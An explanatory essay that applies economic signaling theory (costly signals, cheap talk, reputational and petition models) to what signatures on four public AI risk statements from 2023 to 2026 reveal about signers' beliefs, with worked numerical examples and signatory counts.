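# What signing an AI risk statement signals: cheap talk and costly commitment

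## What is a costly signal, and which AI risk statements are in question?

An AI risk statement is a short public text whose signers warn that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and usually call for action. Since March 2023, researchers, company executives and public figures have signed a series of them. Organisers collect these names to show an audience what the signers think, which it cannot observe directly. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about the risk of extinction. The statement's page gives one aim as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, so that people know this and also know that everyone else knows it.

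Some people sign one AI risk statement but not another. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the extinction statement. Each runs a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. In October 2025 another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No head of a US frontier lab signed it. Futurism's *Steves Unite* listed Altman and Amodei among those who had not signed, along with Elon Musk of xAI, who had signed an earlier letter calling for a pause.

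One possible explanation for this is that the 2023 signatures were empty. Another is that the lab heads meant what they signed but thought a prohibition was the wrong remedy. A third is that no chief executive can publicly ask for a ban on the company's main project, whatever that executive believes. Economists have developed theory for inferences of this kind, beginning with the case of hiring.

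### Spence's job-market model

A signal is an observable act that an audience uses to infer something it cannot see, such as a belief or an intention. The standard account is the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers cannot tell which workers are more able when they hire, but they can see who holds a credential. The credential does not make workers more able. Spence asked whether employers could still sensibly pay more to workers who hold it.

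Suppose that over one contract an able worker produces $80,000 of value and a less able worker $50,000, and that employers pay what they expect to get. If employers treat the credential as proof of ability, it raises a worker's pay by $30,000. Suppose also that it costs an able worker $20,000 in fees, time and effort, and a less able worker, who needs more of all three, $40,000. The able worker gains $10,000 by getting the credential, while the less able worker would lose $10,000 and so doesn't get it. Since only able workers have the credential, employers find that it does indicate ability and keep paying more for it.

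If the cost to less able workers falls to $28,000 and nothing else changes, they come out $2,000 ahead by getting the credential, so they get it too. Employers find that its holders are a mix of able and less able workers and stop paying the full premium. The credential no longer distinguishes able workers from the rest, although it costs them the same as before.

So the credential sorts workers only if

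cost to the able < wage gain < cost to the less able.

The credential is a credible signal because it costs the two groups different amounts, not because it is expensive. If it cost everybody $29,000, both groups would want it at the full premium of $30,000, and at $31,000 neither would, so no single price can sort them. It would still work if it cost the able nothing, as long as it cost the less able more than $30,000.

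Spence's numerical example also shows this. The two groups have productivities of 1 and 2, so a worker taken for able earns 1 more. A level of education *y* costs the less able *y* and the able *y*/2. If employers require some level *y\**, the less able won't get the education when *y\** > 1, and the able will when *y\**/2 < 1, so any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the workers perfectly. Employers might settle on 1.1 or 1.9. The higher requirement costs an able worker 0.95 instead of 0.55, but the employer learns nothing more from it.

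The risk a signer took therefore doesn't show by itself how convinced they were. If an employer punishes every signer equally, and convinced and half-hearted signers benefit equally from signing, the punishment will shorten the list without raising the share of signers who are convinced. Spence fixed the reward at the same level for both groups, so only a difference in cost could separate them. In practice, the benefits may differ too. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone presumably values a change in policy more than someone who doubts it, and will accept more punishment to get it. That greater benefit can separate the two groups just as a lower net cost would.

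### Cheap talk, separating and pooling

A costly signal is an act that is informative because it costs the insincere or unconvinced more than it costs the sincere. Cheap talk is a technical term for a message that costs the sender the same whether or not it is true and binds the sender to nothing. Calling a statement cheap talk does not imply that the sender is dishonest.

A sender can incur the cost at two different times. A sunk cost is one the sender incurs when sending the signal, whatever happens next, as when a researcher gives up a salary to speak freely. With a tied-hands signal, such as a company signing a contract with a penalty clause, the sender incurs the cost only if it later breaks the commitment.

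A signal separates when different types of people act differently, and it pools when they all act alike, whether they all sign or all refuse. The heads of the US frontier labs pooled in their response to the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. They may have differed a good deal in how much superintelligence worried them, but an outsider could not tell from that response.

Real cases mostly fall between the two extremes. A useful measure for them is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a signature is if the inference drawn from it is true than if it is false. Suppose 30 of 100 lab executives privately think AI has a serious chance of causing a catastrophe, and 70 do not. If 60% of the worried executives sign a statement, and 20% of the others sign because it looks responsible or because a colleague asked, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3.

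The list now has 18 worried signers and 14 unworried ones. Before seeing it, an observer should have given any executive a 30% chance of being worried. For an executive who signed, the chance is 18 out of 32, or about 56%. Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in odds. The starting odds are 30 to 70, and worried executives are three times as likely to sign, so the odds for a signer are 90 to 70. Not signing is also evidence, since only 12 of the 68 who did not sign are worried, or about 18%.

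If 90% of both groups had signed, the ratio would have been 1, and the observer would have learned nothing about whether the signers were worried, however impressive the list was. A single signature would have proved that the signer was worried if none of the unworried had signed.

A likelihood ratio is specific to the claim being tested. The same signature might have a ratio of 3 for "this executive is worried" and close to 1 for "this executive would slow the company down", if executives who would never slow it down are just as ready to sign. Much of the argument over AI risk statements comes from people treating an answer about the first claim as if it settled the second.

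The ratio also depends on probabilities, which can't be calculated from the number of signatories alone. Fortune (2023) reported about 1,100 signatories to the pause letter in March 2023. In July, it reported that more than 1,370 people had signed a counter-letter insisting that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity". These counts are not enough to conclude that opinion reversed in four months, because neither comes with a signing rate, the share of people who could have signed who did.

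### The four statements

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories first heard of the letter when someone asked them to sign it. By 31 March 2023 they included over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. Someone shared the letter on social media before its release, and people "incorrectly and maliciously" added names to the list. The institute now says it puts every name it publishes through email checks, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review. It reserves the label "verified" for people it has contacted directly or who have publicly declared that they signed.

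Altman did not sign the pause letter, complaining that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) remarked that the 22-word extinction statement he signed two months later had hardly any more. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, described the statement's first signers as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI. The published list is broader and includes Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and several Chinese academics. The organisers confirmed signers by email and published only the names of people above a certain standing.

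The Future of Life Institute sought a broad range of signatories for its superintelligence statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* counted more than 850 public figures. Anyone could sign online, and by the evening of launch day the institute had more than 15,000 signatures. A later newsletter from the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000. One copy of the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* shows 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's index of its letters gives 134,015. Most of that growth must come from the general public, so it is some evidence of popular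 support but very little evidence of what people with inside knowledge of AI believe.

"Pacing the Frontier", by contrast, was open only to employees of frontier AI companies. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck. But in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman says that OpenAI helped shape the wording. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text as companies.

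Signers could withhold their names and show only an employer. On launch day, a GitHub user copied the public list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) and counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. The total included 533 staff from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The list kept growing. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) reported 1,273 "verified signatories" on 30 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August.

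The pause letter's demand and latest total below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023).

| Statement | Organiser | Demand | Signatories | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Labs should "immediately pause for at least 6 months" training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | About 1,100 at first; 31,810 at the latest count. Executives, academics, general public | Email checks and staff review, after early fakes |
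| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | More than 350 at launch, by Roose's count. AI experts and public figures | Email checks; a bar for publication |
| Superintelligence statement, 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold | More than 850 public figures at launch; 134,015 at the latest count, mostly general public | Automated filters, plus ratings by other signers |
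| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July 2026 | Guidelight AI Standards, Encode AI | US government should support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" | 1,134 at launch; 1,324 on 2 August 2026. Frontier company employees | Verified; signers may withhold them |

The lists of signatories overlap, which makes comparison easier. Bengio and Hinton signed both the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement. Amodei signed in 2023, did not sign in 2025, and signed again in 2026. A record like Amodei's is more informative than any single signature in it because it shows how the same person responded to different texts.

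### How specific is each demand?

Specificity is how narrowly a statement defines who should do what, when and under what conditions. A statement can be specific on one of these points and vague on another, so a single overall ranking would mislead. The table below instead ranks the four texts on each point separately, with 1 as the most specific.

| Statement | Actor | Action | Timing | Condition for ending |
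|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Extinction statement | 4 | 4 | 4 | none |
| Superintelligence statement | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | 1 | 3 | 3 | none |

Some of these placings are open to argument. The pause letter ranks first on action because it would have halted identifiable training runs, yet "more powerful than GPT-4" has no agreed meaning. The Future of Life Institute conceded this within days, suggesting the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. It said that a pause "could, for example," apply above some threshold, but didn't give one. The letter is clear about when the pause should start but gives only a minimum length of six months. It is fairly specific about who should act, calling on all AI labs to pause and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

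The superintelligence statement is the only one with explicit conditions for lifting the prohibition it proposes. The conditions are "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signers don't specify how to measure either condition or who would judge whether it has been met. The institute released a US poll with the statement, in which 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A poll like that could in principle measure buy-in, but the signers set no figure that would count as strong. They also don't name the body that should impose the prohibition.

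The definition of the AI to be prohibited also differs slightly between the statement and its launch release. The note printed above the statement refers to AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's site now dates 2026, refers to "most" cognitive tasks. A system could meet the release's definition years before it met the note's.

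The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" address one government by name, which is more specific than anything in the other three statements, but they ask it to support the development of "technical and governance tools" that they do not describe. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, noted that the statement left its pacing mechanisms undefined. Several different mechanisms were under discussion that week. Amodei had suggested an agency modelled on the US aviation regulator, with power to halt a dangerous release, and Hassabis wanted a body to review models before launch. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that some experts preferred something like nuclear arms control, with verification and mutual limits. A supporter of any of these proposals could sign, and so could someone who hoped that nobody would ever use the tools,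 since the signers asked no company to slow down now.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the writer Zvi approved of the phrase "address emerging risks" in the open letter, calling it "maximally ambiguous on purpose". Zvi was answering criticism from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought a casual reader would take the phrase to mean models breaking out of test environments, while some signers would have in mind machines that displace humanity.

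That kind of vagueness concerns the danger rather than the remedy, and the statements rank differently on how clearly they describe the danger. The extinction statement comes last or has no entry in every column above, but it is the most direct of the four about what might go wrong. It would be hard to sign it while thinking that the risk of extinction from AI is negligible, whereas a person could sign "Pacing the Frontier" with nothing worse in mind than a wave of cyberattacks. The extinction statement may well be better evidence of whether a lab executive believes AI might end humanity, even though it doesn't ask anyone in particular to do anything specific.

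## Can a signature that costs nothing tell the audience anything?

Most people can sign an online statement in a minute and face no consequences afterward. Their signatures can still be informative, because people with different beliefs may want different things from their audience. In Spence's model, by contrast, all workers want employers to think they are able. If a credential were free to everybody, every worker would get one, and employers would learn nothing from it.

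### When is free talk believable?

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company choosing between a demanding job and an easy one for a new employee, Sally. If she is able, she will enjoy the demanding job but would get bored in the easy one and do it badly. If she isn't, the demanding job will overwhelm her. The company can ask her whether she is able, and she has no reason to lie, since a lie would land her in a job she would hate.

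Now suppose the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor how well Sally does it, so she wants it whatever her ability. She will say she is able in either case, so the company learns nothing by asking. Talk is free in both examples, but what Sally wants the company to believe depends on the truth only in the first. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true.

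A researcher who wants governments to restrict AI only if it is dangerous resembles the first Sally, and that researcher's signature is informative even though it costs nothing. Someone who wants AI restricted whether or not it is dangerous, perhaps to protect jobs, resembles the second. The audience usually can't tell which kind of person has signed.

Even the first Sally could fail to tell the company anything. If the company treated everything she said as noise, she might as well talk at random, and the company would then be right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium: neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Every cheap-talk game has one. But Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to expect babbling between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. In their view, listeners begin with the ordinary meaning of the words and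 then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

Talk about intentions has to pass a further test. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. "I'm off to the Italian place" passes both tests between friends who want to eat together, but a promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both. In their version, two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each partner wants the other to work hard whatever they plan to do themselves, and each does better by slacking whatever the other does.

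Their stag hunt is a more hopeful case. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. A hunter who says "I'll hunt stag" and is believed has good reason to do it. But a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits would also like to be believed, because he gets 8 instead of 7 if the other hunts stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann therefore concluded that the promise isn't credible. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that the argument is strong but suspect that talking would still help a good deal.

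Suppose the head of a frontier lab signs a statement and the audience takes it as a promise to slow down. The promise is empty if each lab would rather race even when its rivals slow down, but talk might help the labs slow down together if each would rather do so provided the others do. Dean's (2017) lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, give an example of talk making cooperation possible. Villagers benefit from a hunt only if everyone joins in. Each knows privately how much trouble going would be, and for a few the trouble outweighs the benefit. Without talk, nobody hunts. If the villagers first call out "yes" or "no", those for whom the benefit outweighs the trouble say yes, and they all hunt if nobody has said no. The free messages work because a villager who doesn't mean to go gains nothing by saying yes.

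### How precise can free talk be?

In practice, experts and governments usually share some aims but not others. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when an informed sender's aims differ somewhat from the receiver's, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

In the textbook example, the sender, here an expert, knows how dangerous a technology is on a scale from 0 to 1. The government knows only that every value is equally likely. The government chooses a level of precaution on the same scale and wants it to equal the danger, while the expert wants it to exceed the danger by *b*, the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the level chosen and the level that side wanted.

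If *b* were 0.05 and the government took exact figures at face value, an expert who knew the danger was 0.30 would report 0.35. A government that expected this would subtract 0.05, so the expert would report 0.40, and so on. The government therefore couldn't believe any exact figure. It can believe broad messages, because the next message up may exaggerate the danger by more than the expert wants.

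If the government hears only that the danger lies in some interval, its best choice is the midpoint. An expert whose value falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, so the precaution that expert wants has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. Wolitzky (2024), in MIT lecture notes also titled *Cheap Talk*, reduces this condition to a rule for successive boundaries:

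*a*ₙ₊₁ = 2*a*ₙ − *a*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.2. Three intervals have lengths *x*, *x* + 0.2 and *x* + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so *x* is 2/15 and the boundaries fall at 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals would need a negative *x*, so this expert can credibly use at most three messages.

| Message | Danger lies between | Government's precaution |
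|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 |

An expert who knows the danger is 0.40 would like a precaution of 0.45. Saying "medium" leads to a precaution of 0.30 and saying "high" leads to 0.73, which is further from 0.45, so the expert honestly says "medium". Because the expert leans towards alarm, the more alarming messages are vaguer, and the government learns the level of danger most precisely when the expert says it is low.

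As the bias grows, the expert can credibly send fewer distinct messages. At *b* = 0.1 there are only two, and at 0.25 or above the expert can convey nothing. Wolitzky points out that in this example both sides prefer the more informative equilibrium, so a biased expert would also be better off if more precise messages were credible.

A statement offers only two messages: sign or don't. With a bias of 0.05, the expert signs if the danger is above 0.4. The government's estimate of the danger starts at 0.50, and should rise to 0.70 if the expert signs and fall to 0.20 if not. With a bias of 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.1, so nearly every expert signs and a signature raises the government's estimate only to 0.55. A free signature can therefore be quite informative if it comes from someone with a slight bias, but is barely informative if it comes from a committed campaigner.

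Kawamura, in work on committees and non-binding referendums, finds that yes-or-no messages are a robust way to communicate when exaggeration is the main problem. Someone who can only answer yes or no can't overstate how strongly the facts support a yes, so having just two options isn't necessarily a defect.

### Signing to protect a reputation

Experts also care what the audience will think of them. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models experts who care only about looking well informed. The audience hears an expert's report, later learns the truth and compares the two. Even though the audience can check their reports this way, these experts generally aren't honest.

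Suppose everybody starts out 80% sure that a technology is safe, and an expert has private evidence that it is dangerous. Evidence of this kind is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the expert should now think danger is about 37% likely, up from 20%. Safety is still more likely, so an expert who wants to be proved right says the technology is safe and doesn't mention the evidence. With two possible outcomes and evidence of this quality, experts report honestly only if the starting probability is between 30% and 70%. When there are many possible outcomes, experts typically move their reports towards what the audience already expects, because they fear that an extreme report will make their information look bad.

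In an earlier version of *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) found that such experts can credibly send at most two messages, however rich the language available to them. They can convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength, and much the same is true of a signature.

The model depends on the audience finding out who was right. An expert who correctly warned of extinction would have no audience left to give them credit, while one who was wrong might face years of ridicule, which would discourage warnings further. However, more able experts tend to hold more extreme views, because they have better evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts will therefore exaggerate to look able if they know how able they are and the audience takes their stated beliefs at face value.

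Experts may also worry that the audience will think them biased. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor policy. Racists oppose the policy too, so advising against it would make a policymaker more likely to think the adviser racist and discount any later advice. An adviser who cares enough about future influence will recommend the policy instead. The policymaker knows this and so learns nothing from the recommendation. The adviser in this model cares about reputation only as a means of being heard on later questions.

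A machine-learning researcher who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe may be in the same position, if colleagues associate that view with cranks. Refusing to sign would then be weak evidence that the researcher isn't worried. If worry later becomes respectable, some people who are hardly worried will sign to avoid seeming complacent. How much weight a signature deserves can therefore depend on the year it was signed.

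### Why more signatures may not mean more information

These individual distortions may not cancel out even with many signers. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann 1993) examines how a political leader should interpret the size of a protest when taking part is costly. Some extremists take part whatever they know, to push the leader their way, while others always stay home, hoping that an uninformed leader will do what they want. Moderates who are nearly indifferent don't take part either. The leader learns only from the remaining moderates, who care enough to act and whose choice depends on their evidence.

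The leader in Lohmann's model therefore subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout and changes policy if the remainder exceeds some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 300 and 1,000 people sign. If the leader expected 600 people to sign regardless, the other 400 are enough to change policy, but if the leader expected 800, the remaining 200 are not.

Battaglini (2017) reached a more pessimistic result in *Public Protests and Policy Making*. If each citizen's evidence is too imprecise, a petition can't pool what the citizens know, no matter how many of them there are and even if they disagree only slightly with the policymaker. This is because of how signers reason about the one situation in which their own signature would change the outcome.

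Suppose 101 experts each have evidence that is right 60% of the time, and danger and safety start out equally likely. The experts think the government should act if danger is more likely than not, but the government wants to be 90% sure of danger before it acts. Each alarming piece of evidence multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each reassuring piece divides them by 1.5. If the experts sign exactly when their own evidence is alarming, 53 signatures raise the government's estimate of the probability of danger to 88% and 54 raise it to 94%, so the government acts if at least 54 experts sign.

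The signature of an expert with reassuring evidence matters only if exactly 53 of the others sign. In that case there are 53 alarming pieces of evidence against 48 reassuring ones, including the expert's own, and danger is 88% likely. That is well above the expert's own standard for action, so the expert signs despite the reassuring evidence. The others reason the same way, so everybody signs and the government learns nothing. More signers don't help, because with 10,001 experts the government still needs seven more alarming than reassuring pieces of evidence, and an expert with reassuring evidence whose signature would be decisive still finds danger 88% likely.

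If each expert's evidence were right 95% of the time, the government would need only one more alarming piece of evidence than reassuring ones, so it would act at 51 signatures. An expert with reassuring evidence could change the decision only if the others were split 50 to 50. Danger would then be just 5% likely, so the expert wouldn't sign. Experts would still sign honestly because each one's own evidence would outweigh what the tie implies.

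Few people who sign an open letter consciously ask what would be true if their signature were the decisive one, but a simpler version of this reasoning is fairly common. They think that the cause needs support, that it will get nowhere unless many others agree, and that if many others do agree, it is probably right. Someone who thinks this way will sign despite private doubts.

*Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) tested the theory experimentally in a laboratory and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants faced a choice between two policies, and which one was better depended on a hidden state of the world. Some citizens received private clues about that state. Each citizen decided whether to protest, and the policymaker saw their actions before choosing a policy. The experimenters varied how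 far the citizens' interests conflicted with the policymaker's. In one version citizens acted alone, and in the other they first saw all the clues in their social group.

In both samples, protests were less informative when conflict was high, and policymakers paid less attention to them. Policymakers also made worse choices, though this effect was statistically significant only in the Mechanical Turk sample. Sharing clues made protests more informative in both samples and improved policymakers' choices in the Mechanical Turk sample. A group that shares clues acts on several of them, so its evidence is more precise than any one member's.

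Citizens who acted alone still followed their private clues more closely than the theory predicts. Real petitions therefore probably convey some information even when interests conflict, although the experiment supports the claim that such conflict makes them less informative.

Battaglini and colleagues attribute the breakdown to the policymaker's inability to commit to a threshold in advance. With such a commitment, a petition would work like an election, and elections generally pool information well. In *Slacktivism*, Ginzburg (2019) studied petitions that do have a fixed threshold, such as those on the UK parliament's website, which are considered for debate once they reach 100,000 signatures. In Ginzburg's model, signing costs almost nothing and citizens are unsure whether the legislature will approve the petition. A higher threshold leads more people to sign, so a large total may partly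 reflect a high threshold. Even with a fixed threshold, the petition fails to pool information if each citizen's evidence is too weak.

In *Trust, Coordination, and The Industrial Organization of Political Activism*, Battaglini and Bénabou (2003) modelled a few interest groups lobbying one policymaker. If the policymaker acts only when two groups both lobby, each group's lobbying matters only when the other lobbies too. Each can then rely on the other for confirmation, so it lobbies more often on weak evidence. If one group is enough, the other's silence counts against the group that lobbies, which has to be more honest to be believed. By this reasoning, an audience that dismisses any statement without a very long list of names encourages people to sign more casually.

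### What do participation costs and activists change?

*Informal Elections with Dispersed Information* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) adds two realistic features to Battaglini's model. Taking part is a burden for some people and a pleasure for others, and an unpredictable number of activists take part regardless of the evidence. Citizens who enjoy taking part, or hardly mind it, always do, while those who find it a heavy burden never do. People in between take part only if their own evidence favours the cause, and the policymaker learns only from them.

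Ekmekci and Lauermann find that costs can make a protest more informative. If taking part costs almost nothing and the policymaker is much harder to persuade than the citizens, even citizens with reassuring evidence join in, as in the example of the 101 experts. A cost keeps some of them at home because they expect to gain less from a policy change than citizens with alarming evidence do.

This information is easily lost, however. When activists make turnout a very noisy signal, the policymaker is unlikely to react to it, so people whose choice depends on their evidence have little reason to come. As they stay away, turnout becomes even less informative. Ekmekci and Lauermann show that a small change in costs can be enough to keep all of these people away.

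To see how noise affects a list of signatures, suppose that 30% of experts would sign a statement whatever their evidence, 40% would never sign, and the remaining 30% would sign only if their own evidence alarmed them. If the danger is real, the evidence alarms two-thirds of this last group. If it isn't, the evidence alarms one-third. So 50% of all experts sign in the first case and 40% in the second.

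Suppose the organisers invite 1,000 experts and 500 sign. If each expert decided independently, each signature would multiply the odds of alarm by 0.5/0.4 and each refusal would multiply them by 0.5/0.6. The combined likelihood ratio would be about 730 million, so an observer who started with an open mind would become almost certain of alarm.

But some influences affect everybody's decision at once. The organisers may have written mainly to people they knew to be sympathetic, a famous colleague may have signed first, or the invitation may have gone out in the week of an alarming news story. Suppose these influences, which here stand for the organisers' reach, shift the overall signing rate with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A signing rate of 50% is then the expected rate if experts are alarmed, and only one standard deviation above the expected rate if they aren't. Ekmekci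 and Lauermann's formula, which compares the heights of two bell curves at the observed turnout, gives a likelihood ratio of e^½, or about 1.65. An observer who began by putting the chance that experts are alarmed at 50% should raise it to about 62%.

Inviting 100,000 experts instead of 1,000 would leave that figure almost unchanged, because more signatures don't reduce an error that all the signers share. They reduce only the error from individual quirks, which is already below two percentage points with 1,000 invitations.

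| Standard deviation of the shared error | Likelihood ratio at a 50% signing rate | A 50% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 270,000 | nearly 100% |
| 5 points | 7.4 | 88% |
| 10 points | 1.65 | 62% |
| 20 points | 1.13 | 53% |

The table's figures exclude individual quirks, as if the organisers had invited an unlimited number of people. Halving the shared error from 10 points to 5 helps far more than multiplying the number of signatures by a hundred. A second statement also helps if its organisers reach people in a different way and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Two such results at 50% would give a combined ratio of 2.7 and move the observer to 73%. A second appeal through the same mailing list would add much less.

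The observed signing rate also matters. With a shared error of 10 points, a rate of 60% would raise the prior to 82%, while a rate of 45% would leave it unchanged. A rate of 30% would lower it to 18%, even if that meant many thousands of names. A reader who sees only the number of names can't tell these cases apart.

### Warnings from speakers with something to gain

Some of the most prominent signatures come from people with a large financial stake in AI. Morris's model shows how an audience should treat advice from someone who may be biased. Suppose danger and safety start out equally likely, and an adviser has evidence that is right 80% of the time. The audience thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased, and a biased adviser always gives the same advice.

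If the audience suspects a bias towards reassurance, as with a company selling the technology, only an honest adviser would give a warning. The audience can take the warning at face value and raise its estimate of the danger from 50% to 80%. Reassurance from the same adviser might be honest or salesmanship, so it lowers the estimate only to 40%. If the audience suspects a bias towards alarm, a warning raises the estimate only to 60%, while reassurance lowers it to 20%.

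The general formula for advice that matches the suspected bias is

(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

where λ is the probability that the adviser is honest and γ is how often the evidence is right. If the audience gives the adviser only a 10% chance of being honest, a warning from a suspected alarmist moves it from 50% to just under 52%. A warning from a suspected salesman still moves it to 80%, since a real salesman would never have given one.

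A warning persuades more when it goes against the speaker's interest, even if speaking costs nothing. The effect depends on which way the audience thinks the speaker is biased. An audience that thinks a lab head wants to sell AI without interference should be impressed when that person signs a statement about extinction. Critics who call such warnings marketing think the speaker is biased towards alarm, and on that assumption they are right to discount the warnings.

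These figures hold only if the biased adviser has no reason to seem honest. Morris finds that when the audience will need advice again, a biased adviser may speak against their own interest now to be trusted later. An executive who expects to spend years arguing with regulators has this reason to seem honest. The figures fit better when the warning comes from someone who wants nothing further from the audience.

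The speaker's interest in being believed is obvious when the audience is a competitor. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) models two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting dangers. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A lab that persuades its rival to stop and deal with a danger may gain ground in the race, so the rival has reason to suspect exaggeration. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the warning isn't self-signaling, because the lab would want to be believed even if the warning were false.

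The labs in this model can become trapped when each sets its threshold for action too high for fear of losing its place. Even compelling warnings then fail to bring about joint action. Disclosing only the most frightening evidence can make this worse by undermining trust in whatever the labs share. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. A signature from a rival's chief executive gives a lab no such evidence to check.

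## What does signing an AI risk statement cost?

An audience that can't check the evidence behind a warning can still ask what the warning cost the person who gave it. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) classifies such costs by whether the sender incurs them immediately or later, and whether their size depends on what the sender does next. This adds two types of cost to the two that political scientists had mostly worked with, sunk costs and tied hands.

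An installment cost, like the cost of breaking a commitment, comes after the signal is sent, but the sender bears it whatever happens. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost.

A reducible cost is one the sender incurs immediately but can partly recover by following through. A threat to move out after a quarrel is more believable if the person has packed, because the packing is wasted effort unless they leave. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantanamo, and Soviet intelligence reported an order for US hospitals to prepare for casualties. Both steps made the threat to fight more believable because they reduced the harm a war would do to the United States, even though they didn't make an American victory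 more likely.

Quek tested all four types in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | What following through changes | Rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
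|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | Nothing | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | Later | Nothing | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | At once | The sender recovers the cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover it. For the other three types of cost, participants rated the slightly costly threat a little below the free one, though the differences could easily be due to chance. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender lacks the resolve for a bigger one. Judging an invented country at war is very different from judging a colleague's signature, but the results are a reason to doubt that a mildly inconvenient signature earns much more trust than a free one.

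Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four types to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. A company can tie its hands by publicly promising to test its models, or sink costs by building test facilities. Tracking how data centres use their AI chips is an installment cost because the work goes on for years. CSET's examples of reducible costs include investment in interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine. The company presumably gets a return on that investment if it later has to show that a model is safe.

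### Which of these does a signer pay?

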